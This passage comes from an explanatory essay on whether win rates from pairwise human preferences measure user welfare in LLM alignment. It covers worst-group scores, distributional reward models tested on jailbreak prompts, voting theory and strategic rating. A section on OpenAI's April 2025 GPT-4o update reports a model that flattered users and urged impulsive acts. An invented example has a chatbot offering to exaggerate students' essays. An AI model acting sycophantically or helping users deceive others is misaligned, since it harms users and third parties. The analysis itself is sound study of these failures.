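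The adaptive method wasn't always better. On a US survey, the smallest model averaged 0.823 with the lowest-reward method and 0.780 with the adaptive one. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked the answers to the same survey, the lowest-reward method gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score (0.294 against 0.285) but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions. Because the surveys had gaps, another model predicted the groups' preferences, and the scores measure agreement with those predictions.

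In the same experiments, Srewa and colleagues trained each model on only the most common answer to each question before the reinforcement learning. For Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the average ranking score on the international survey from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst-served group's score from 0.434 to 0.329. Agreement fell for every kind of group on that survey, including the better-served ones.

A worst-group score can also hide harm. High-income students have the lower utility under both responses, so replacing Full with Brief raises the score from 0.50 to 0.53, even though low-income students lose 0.10. The score measures only the lowest group's utility, so it can miss losses to other groups.

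*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead compares each group's welfare with the most that group could get from any available fixed choice or random mix of choices. Its method, GLHF, bounds how far each group falls short of that benchmark. In the running example, the largest shortfall from a group's own best response is 0.80 for Omit, 0.10 for Brief and 0.05 for Full, so Full ranks first, although the ordinary worst-off rule selects Brief. Measuring shortfalls prevents a group from dominating the result just because no response can serve it well, but it still requires group labels.

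Sampling error usually makes a worst-group figure too low, because the figure is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a chatbot serves ten groups equally well, and each group's win rate has a standard error of three percentage points. The lowest win rate will be about 4.6 points below the true value on average. Small groups are the most likely to rank last by chance, and training that reweights groups by their scores would respond to this noise. A developer can reduce the error by pulling small groups' estimates towards the overall average, but this also hides some real differences.

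### Estimating the spread of utilities without group labels

Many datasets don't record the characteristic that distinguishes the people who are harmed. A college chatbot's data may not include students' family income, and the people harmed may share no demographic trait, as with those who find tables hard to read. Recording more characteristics helps only up to a point, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and 100,000 votes would average about 98 for each.

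Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for this situation. Instead of one score per response, the reward model estimates a whole distribution of utilities. In the simplest version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

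where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. A response with a wide spread sometimes loses to much weaker opponents and sometimes beats much stronger ones, and the training procedure infers the spread from such results. A second version replaces the bell curve with a list of possible utility levels and estimates a probability for each.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but they removed the record of which instruction each rater had followed. In the simplest version, the text of a response explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone and 53% on both together. The drop to 53% is a correct sign that something unrecorded affects the ratings.

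A developer can use the distribution by scoring each response at a low quantile instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile and tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
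|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of levels, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the 1% quantile reduced the jailbreak rate by up to half compared with the ordinary reward model, but lowered accuracy by about two points. Estimating a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when the researchers used the mean. The disagreement in this test came from two instructions that the researchers knew about, so it was probably easier to detect than disagreement from an unknown minority would be.

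Single votes provide limited information about spread. The two populations with the models A to F have identical pairwise win rates, so this method would estimate the same distribution for F in both, even though everyone ranks F fourth in one population and either first or last in the other. The estimated spread also includes raters' mistakes, so a low quantile penalizes responses that are hard to judge, even if they harm nobody.

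Even an accurate quantile can miss harm. The 1% quantile does not reflect how badly off a group smaller than 1% of the population is. Quantiles also describe only the distribution of utilities, not who has which utility. If a new response swapped the utilities of the top and bottom halves of the population, half the population could lose heavily while every quantile stayed the same.

Imai and colleagues' method, MixDPO, also works without group labels. It allows β to vary between comparisons, so some choices can count as more decisive than others. On PRISM, it increased the margins for every demographic characteristic they examined and raised one model's win rate over a baseline from 51.1% to as much as 62.3%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But on a more uniform dataset, one version of MixDPO lowered that model's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%. The method also assumes that all raters share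 one underlying idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. Students who want opposite things don't fit this assumption, so MixDPO would still favor Omit over Full.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also act earlier, when deciding whose judgments to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human labels for only 20% of comparisons and uses an AI model to predict the rest from people's profiles. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. Their method collects human labels where the expected gain is largest, and can give extra weight to people whose preferences the data represent badly or to a chosen target group.

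The tests mainly used simulated people and measured how accurately the labels matched their preferences. In one of the four main collections, choosing comparisons at random gave an average accuracy of 85.5%, and 81.8% for the worst-served tenth. The proposed method raised these to 90.4% and 87.5%, even without giving anyone extra weight.

Doubling the weight of a target group that made up a tenth of the people raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but it used more than a third of the budget and lowered both the average score and the score of the worst-served tenth. Giving extra weight to badly represented people, without a target group, raised the worst-served tenth's score by at most 0.3 points. After the researchers trained a language model on the labels, the differences almost disappeared. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the weights, no score for people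 in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points. Finding the AI model's errors therefore mattered much more than deciding whose errors to correct first.

Ding and colleagues estimate an AI model's errors by comparing its predictions with those of other AI models, which can miss errors about exactly the people at risk. Suppose every model gives a 98% probability that a low-income student prefers Omit, but the student does not. The estimated error is only 0.02, on a scale where a coin-flip prediction scores 0.25, while the true error is 0.96. The method would therefore collect its labels elsewhere. Choosing some questions at random would catch such shared mistakes, but would leave fewer labels for cases where the models already disagree.

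### When the worst-off have extreme preferences

Measures that protect the worst-off can give great power to a few people. Suppose 1% of users want the chatbot to tell students not to go to college. They get a utility of 0.60 from this response, Skip, and zero from Omit, Brief or Full. Everyone else gets 0.05 from Skip. The worst-off rule selects Skip, because the lowest utility is 0.05 under Skip and zero under every other response. Average utility falls from 0.58 with Brief to 0.06 with Skip.

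Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about extreme preferences applies here, and the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested had a milder form of the same problem. Raters could also exploit a rule that gives the most weight to the lowest-scoring group, because members of that group gain by reporting that every response except their favorite is worthless.

Ignoring very small groups would avoid this result. A rule that uses the fifth percentile selects Brief, and local stability doesn't give 1% of users a place on any list of fewer than 101 models. But a different 1% might use screen readers that can read only one format, and have the same utilities as the people who want Skip. No formula that uses only utilities can protect one group and ignore the other, so someone has to judge which preferences deserve protection and state that judgment openly.

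Defining harm as a loss removes part of the problem, because low utility alone then doesn't give people a veto over a change. The people who want Skip get no utility from either Omit or Brief, so a developer who replaces Omit with Brief doesn't harm them. However, this depends on the starting point. If the chatbot already wrote Skip, any other response would lower their utility by 0.60, and a rule against harming anyone would keep Skip in place.

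### What each figure conceals

A developer can combine several of these figures, since they conceal different things.

| Figure | What it shows | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a stated alternative | How many raters gain, if they make no mistakes | How much the others lose |
| Borda or Bradley–Terry score | How a response does on average against the comparison pool | Whether raters agree that it is mediocre or are split between love and rejection |
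| Mean rating or average utility | The net gain, if raters' scales are comparable | How many people lose, and who they are |
| Average with equal weight for each group | Whether gains to a large group outweigh losses to a small one only because of its size | Opposite effects that cancel, and losses within a group |
| Worst group's average | How well off the lowest labeled group is | Losses to groups that stay above the lowest, and to people without a label |
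| Low quantile of utility | How well off people near the bottom are | Groups smaller than the quantile, and people who trade places |
| Top-$k$ list that is locally stable | That no group larger than 1/$k$ agrees on an excluded model it prefers to the whole list | Losses to smaller groups, and the size of any loss |

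## The argument for win rates as welfare, premise by premise

Every practical measure of welfare leaves something out, so the gaps described so far don't by themselves rule out win rates. In its strongest form, the argument for using them has four premises:

1. A rater's choice shows which response is better for that rater.
2. The raters stand in for all the people whom the responses affect.
3. Each person should count once, whatever the strength of their preference.
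4. The opponents are the relevant alternatives.

If all four premises hold, a higher win rate means higher welfare. Defenders can allow for some mistaken votes and some untypical raters, as long as the errors don't mostly favor the same side.

The rule that each person counts once can be a moral principle or an estimate. As a principle, it says that everyone's wishes should count equally, even when one person has much more at stake. Welfare is then the number of people who get the response they prefer, which is narrower than what most people mean by being better off. As an estimate, it assumes that people on both sides of a vote have about the same amount at stake, so counting them approximates adding up their utilities. Evidence that a minority cares more would refute the estimate but not the principle.

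### Reasons to count each person once

One defense of the principle comes from a theorem about fair procedures. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives four:

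- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of votes.
- Anonymity: it treats all voters alike.
- Neutrality: it treats both options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: an extra vote for an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favor.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, swapping the two options changes nothing, so neutrality requires a tie. If one voter then changes sides, the option that gains the vote wins, and further votes for it can't undo that win. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

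May's theorem covers only rules that take one vote per person as their input. It shows that majority rule is a fair way to count votes, but it doesn't compare majority rule with a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences.

The political scientist Douglas Rae considered a committee member who doesn't yet know what the committee will vote on. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that if members vote independently, simple majority rule minimizes the chance that a typical member ends up on the losing side, compared with rules that require a different number of votes to pass a motion. Majority rule does this because it sides with the larger group on every motion, and no other decision would satisfy more members. In a committee of five whose members are equally likely to vote either way, each member gets their way 69% of the time under majority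 rule but only 53% of the time if every motion needs unanimous support.

When a developer chooses between two responses, picking the winner of an error-free vote gives the most people the response they prefer. It also gives the highest average utility if everyone has the same amount at stake.

Some defenders add that nobody can measure stakes well enough to use them. To check whether a student prefers Omit to Full, a developer can offer both and see which the student picks. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that no known experiment verifies the size of a preference in the same way. Choices between gambles come closest, but they measure attitudes to risk rather than the size of a preference.

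This scepticism doesn't support the conclusion that a higher win rate means higher welfare. If nobody can compare one student's gain with another's loss, nobody can say that gains for 80% of students outweigh losses for 20%. A consistent sceptic could call a change better only when nobody loses. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes, following Amartya Sen, that people's rankings may be enough for a voting method but not for judging how good an outcome is for society. A developer can pick a response by counting votes, without comparing people's gains and losses, but claiming that the winner makes people better off requires that comparison.

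### Maskin's case for the Borda rule

Maskin's paper also contains a new defense of the Borda score, arguing that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it stops a rule from using any evidence about strength of preference. Suppose 45% of voters rank three options x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. If each option faces the other two equally often, x has an average win rate of 72.5% and y has 55%. If the first group now moves z to last place, y overtakes x by 77.5% to 72.5%, although no voter has changed their order of x and y.

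Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. Maskin defends the reversal, arguing that someone who places z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them than someone who ranks them next to each other. If a person's utilities for three options are random numbers between 0 and 1, for instance, the highest exceeds the lowest by 0.50 on average but exceeds the middle one by only 0.25.

Maskin therefore allows the group's order of two options to depend on how many other options each voter places between them. He proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that meets this modified condition, versions of May's conditions, and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency requires that if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes first when the groups merge.

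The modified condition doesn't single out the Borda rule without an added requirement of this kind. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, doesn't require ranking consistency and constructs rules for three options that satisfy the condition, treat all voters equally and all options equally, and respond positively to votes, but are far from the Borda rule.

Maskin's argument supports average win rates, but it doesn't support counting each person once regardless of how strong their preference is. He favors the Borda rule because rankings carry some information about how strong preferences are. That information only compares the gaps within one person's ranking, so the rule still doesn't account for low-income students having more at stake.

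The inference also requires an observer who can't tell the options apart in advance. Maskin considers this reasonable for a society that adopts a rule long before it knows what the options will be. But a developer evaluating answers about financial aid already knows what they say and can guess who needs them.

### What comparison data can support

A machine learning argument reaches win rates from the data instead of from fairness. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which scores for a language model follow from comparison data without further assumptions. They set two conditions:

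- With one prompt, one possible response and one opponent, the score must rise with the chance that raters prefer the response.
- The score must respect frequencies. If a model behaves like model 1 in 70% of cases and like model 2 in 30%, its score must be the 70–30 average of theirs. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Any evaluation is a mixture of cases with one prompt, one response and one opponent, so the two conditions lead to

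$$\text{score} = \text{average of } h\big(P(y \succ z)\big)$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the chance that raters prefer response $y$ to opponent $z$, and $h$ is any increasing function. The average runs over prompts, the model's responses and the opponents. With $h(p) = p$, the score is the ordinary win rate.

Different choices of $h$ can rank models differently. Suppose model P wins 60% of comparisons on every prompt, while model Q wins 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. P has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. But if $h$ is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which corresponds to average reward in the Bradley–Terry model, Q scores 1.43 and P scores 0.41. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of $h$ doesn't affect which model is best when the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters exactly, but disagreement among raters can easily make that assumption false.

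The result covers only what comparison data can support on its own. It would justify win rates as a welfare measure only if nothing outside the data mattered to welfare. Average utility fails the test because it needs information that the votes don't contain. That information may still be relevant to welfare, so the failure is a reason to collect it.

### Intense minorities

The standard objection to counting each person once is that a majority with little at stake can outvote a minority with a lot at stake, as when Omit beats Full. In such cases, Rae's reasoning counts against win rates. A student who doesn't know whether their family will have a high or a low income would have an 80% chance of getting their preferred response with Omit, but an expected utility of 0.46, compared with 0.58 with Full. Most people in that position would care more about how well they do than about their chance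 of getting the response they prefer.

Defenders can answer that a developer who knows only the vote count has no reason to think one side cares more. Given only that count, the larger side probably gains more in total. This estimate is fair for a pair of unlabelled responses, but not after the developer reads them and sees that one explains how to pay for college.

A stronger reply is that people can exaggerate. If students rate responses from 0 to 1 and the developer picks the highest average, a high-income student who slightly prefers Omit has a reason to rate Omit 1 and Full 0. If 16% of high-income students do this and everyone else rates honestly, Omit overtakes Full. If every student rates their preferred response 1 and the other 0, Omit averages 0.80 and Full 0.20, which are their win rates. Maskin notes that rules based on strength of preference give people a reason to exaggerate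 even with only two options, while in a majority vote between two options, voting honestly is always best.

Schmitz and Tröger (2010) prove a general version of this point in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*. With two options, a rule that treats all voters alike and is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, must ignore how strongly people say they feel. A person who prefers Full wants it to win whether they care a little or a lot. If a stronger report made Full more likely to win, everyone who prefers Full would send the strongest report possible.

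They also work out when majority rule is the best of these rules, assuming that people are equally likely to want either option. It is best when people's preferences are independent, or when one person's strong preference makes similar preferences in others more likely. It may not be best when small minorities tend to care more than the majorities they face. In that case, before knowing which side they will be on, everyone can expect to do better under a rule that tosses a coin unless the majority is large enough. The rule can't give the minority its way instead, because people would then gain by voting against their own preference.

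But the proof rules out only the use of *reported* strength. A developer can also learn about stakes from other sources, such as the size of a Pell Grant or interviews with students, and set the voting threshold before anyone votes. If supporters of Full gain 0.80 and opponents lose 0.05, Full has the higher average utility whenever its share of support $s$ satisfies

$$0.80\,s > 0.05\,(1-s)$$

which means more than about 5.9%. A rule that selects Full above this threshold is strategyproof, since an extra vote for Full can only help it. It violates May's neutrality condition because it favors Full in advance. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* accepts that a presumption can justify treating options differently, and its example is the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. The difficulty is that the developer now has to defend an estimate of the stakes, and people who disagree with it can't change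 it by voting.

Many votes together can also reveal more than a single vote. Schmitz and Tröger cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who showed that linking enough independent decisions of the same kind can bring total utility arbitrarily close to its maximum without rewarding misreports. A developer could apply the idea by giving each rater a limited number of "much better" votes. Raters who wasted one on a trivial preference would have fewer left for the prompts that matter to them. But if every rater got the same number, people with more at stake overall would still have no more influence than others.

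### Choices that mislead about what is better for the rater

Win rates can also mislead when raters agree. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

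The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new model. These tests track ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. The results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

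OpenAI's account includes no win rates, and the company changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update after two days of monitoring how people used it, including their feedback. This weakens the objection that the company was overruling users who liked agreeable answers and were perhaps better off with them. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

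More votes don't help with this kind of error, because it pushes most raters in the same direction. A better way of combining votes doesn't help either, since every rater could prefer the flattering answer and be worse off with it.

### Strategic votes

A rater who knows what is best for them may still vote for something else. Suppose low-income students make up 40% of raters instead of 20%, and raters compare each pair of Omit, Brief and Full equally often. Honest votes give Omit an average win rate of 60%, Brief 50% and Full 40%. If all low-income students falsely vote for Brief over Full, Brief rises to 70% and wins, though just over half of them would be enough. When Brief wins instead of Omit, each low-income student gains 0.70 and each high-income student loses 0.02.

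Wojtowicz and colleagues object to misreporting because it harms other people. Here the harm is small and average utility rises, so a false vote isn't always bad for welfare. But it does make the votes misleading as evidence, because every student now appears to prefer Brief to Full, although 40% of them prefer Full.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two strategyproof ways to combine raters' preferences. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and records only which response each rater prefers. The other follows the preferences of a randomly chosen rater. Neither method necessarily raises welfare. In the original example, the separate vote between Omit and Full selects Omit, and the randomly chosen rater has a high income 80% of the time.

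Both methods start from preferences that raters have reported in full, while actual training has to estimate them from noisy comparisons. For this estimation, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. As the name indicates, it takes a median of estimated preferences, and one extreme report moves a median less than an average.

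It's hard to tell how common strategic voting is. Visitors to Arena don't know which models they are comparing, and paid annotators may never use the model they help train. Such raters have little reason to lie, but also little reason to think hard about which response would serve them better.

### Concerns that single comparisons cannot express

Even careful and honest raters can't express some of their concerns by comparing two responses at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study a person who cares about how a system treats people across many cases. In one example, the system has to allocate two goods, one at a time, between two recipients. The person cares only about the recipient who gets less, so they want each recipient to get one good.

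When this person is asked who should get the first good, the right answer is whichever recipient won't get the second, but the person isn't told who that is. Flanigan and Si assume that the person weighs both possibilities equally, so the reasons for choosing each recipient cancel exactly. The same happens for the second good. If the person also slightly favors a relative, only that preference affects the answers. The system then learns to give both goods to the relative, which is close to the worst outcome for someone who cares mostly about equality.

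They prove that this holds in general. If a concern gives equally strong reasons for both answers once the person has considered everything the system might do elsewhere, adding or removing that concern changes the answers only in the way a change in choice consistency (β) would. This is true for any number of comparisons, even if the learner knows such concerns might exist.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a rater thinks the chatbot should explain financial aid once in a conversation, either when the student asks about applying or when they ask about costs. In each answer, the explanation is useful if the other answer leaves it out and repetitive otherwise. A rater who sees one prompt at a time may pick the answer with the explanation half the time, just like a rater who doesn't care whether aid is explained. Those votes are as consistent with a chatbot that never mentions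 aid as with the one the rater wants.

Concerns that don't cancel completely can produce a misleading answer instead of none. Suppose someone wants recipient A to get 60% of the goods and B to get 40%. With two goods, an even split comes closest. Flanigan and Si measure the distance from the target by squaring the difference for each recipient and adding the results:

| Who gets the goods | Distance from the target |
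|---|---|
| B gets both | 0.72 |
| One each | 0.02 |
| A gets both | 0.32 |

Giving this good to A reduces the distance by 0.70 if B has the other good, whereas giving it to B reduces the distance by only 0.30 if A has the other good. Someone who weighs both possibilities equally therefore tends to favor giving it to A each time, and a system that learns from these answers gives A everything.

Votes include some of a rater's concerns for other people, such as the preference for a relative, but not all of them, so they record neither self-interest alone nor everything the rater values. This is a problem for a defender who replies that win rates can leave out fairness to others because it isn't part of the rater's own welfare.

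Making people choose can also hide that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Few chatbot comparisons are that difficult, but ties have a similar problem. A rater may declare a tie because nothing important separates two responses, or because each is much better in a different way, and a win rate counts both as half a win.

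Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices. A developer could also show raters whole conversations, or several answers together, so they can see how the parts fit together.

### People who rate and people who are affected

Halpern and colleagues observe that developers have to generalize from comparisons made by a small subset of evaluators to a broader population of users. Cohere's trained annotators and Arena's self-selected visitors are two very different subsets, and the age differences on the HUMAINE leaderboard suggest that who votes can affect the result.

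In the Pell Grant story from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the customers who give feedback may also differ from future users. Suppose low-income students are 20% of the raters but 60% of the students who will use the chatbot. Omit then wins 80% of the votes, although only 40% of future users prefer it to Full. If the company records income, it can correct the win rate by weighting each low-income rater by 3 and each high-income rater by 0.5.

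The correction assumes that low-income raters want the same things as low-income users. That may be false if the students who volunteer to rate are mostly those who have already applied for aid and no longer need the explanation. The students who need it most may not have heard of the chatbot yet, and weighting cannot recover the preferences of people who are missing from the ratings altogether.

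Many people affected by a response never rate anything. A chatbot may write a complaint about a colleague, a letter to a tenant or a summary of a patient's symptoms, and the rater judges it from the position of the person who asked. The gap is clearest in decisions about other people, such as who should get a donated kidney or a delivery of food. Wojtowicz and colleagues study preferences about both, as well as about chatbot responses, and measure how well a system's decisions match the preferences of the people who gave their opinions. This is a reasonable way to study disagreement among those people, but it counts patients' health only through what the raters want for them.

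Win rates can leave out effects on others even if everyone affected is a rater. Suppose the college chatbot offers to exaggerate students' achievements in their application essays. In this invented example, an exaggerated essay is worth 0.10 to the student who sends it, but each student loses 0.15 when all the others send one too. Every student prefers the exaggerated version of their own essay, so it wins 100% of comparisons. But if the chatbot writes such essays for everyone, every student ends up 0.05 worse off. The win rate misses this loss because each student judges only their own response, not the ones other students get.

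### Which opponents matter

The last premise needs less discussion, because a developer can often make it true. An average win rate depends on the comparison pool, as the example with X, Y and Z showed, and Zhang and Ranganath treat the opponents and prompts as the evaluator's choices. For a claim about welfare, the relevant opponent is whatever people would get otherwise, such as the previous version of a model, a competitor's chatbot, a school counselor or no help at all.

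An A/B test of an update usually meets this condition well, since it compares the new model with the one people would otherwise keep using. OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way, but a well-chosen opponent doesn't make up for choices that are a poor guide to what is good for people. A leaderboard's pool is harder to defend as a set of relevant alternatives, since few people choose among hundreds of models, many of which are out of date.

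### Weaker claims that survive

A win rate can still show what a majority prefers. A minority's strong preferences don't undermine that claim, because it isn't about welfare. The claim requires a stated opponent, one vote per person and raters who rarely make mistakes, since mistakes can reverse the result. It applies only to the population the raters represent. A developer can often support the claim that "most of our annotators preferred this model to the last one."

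A developer can also use a win rate as a screening test, though it is more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to release. If a new model loses badly to its predecessor, something has probably gone wrong, and it makes sense to find out what before release. A good result is weaker evidence, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. A bad result shouldn't lead to automatic rejection either, because Full would get only 20% of the votes against Omit and fail the test.

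The argument holds up best where raters share a standard, such as whether a program runs or a translation is accurate. Their disagreements are then mostly errors, which pooling votes removes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if each rater independently has the same chance of more than one half of picking the better response, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of raters grows. If each rater has a 55% chance, the majority of 1,001 raters is right about 99.9% of the time.

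The theorem also works in reverse. If a confident tone or a flattering remark lowers each rater's chance of being right to 45%, a majority of 1,001 raters is right less than 0.1% of the time. Raters who agree on a standard can still make the same mistake about which response meets it, so a developer needs to check at least a sample of the votes independently, for example by running the program.
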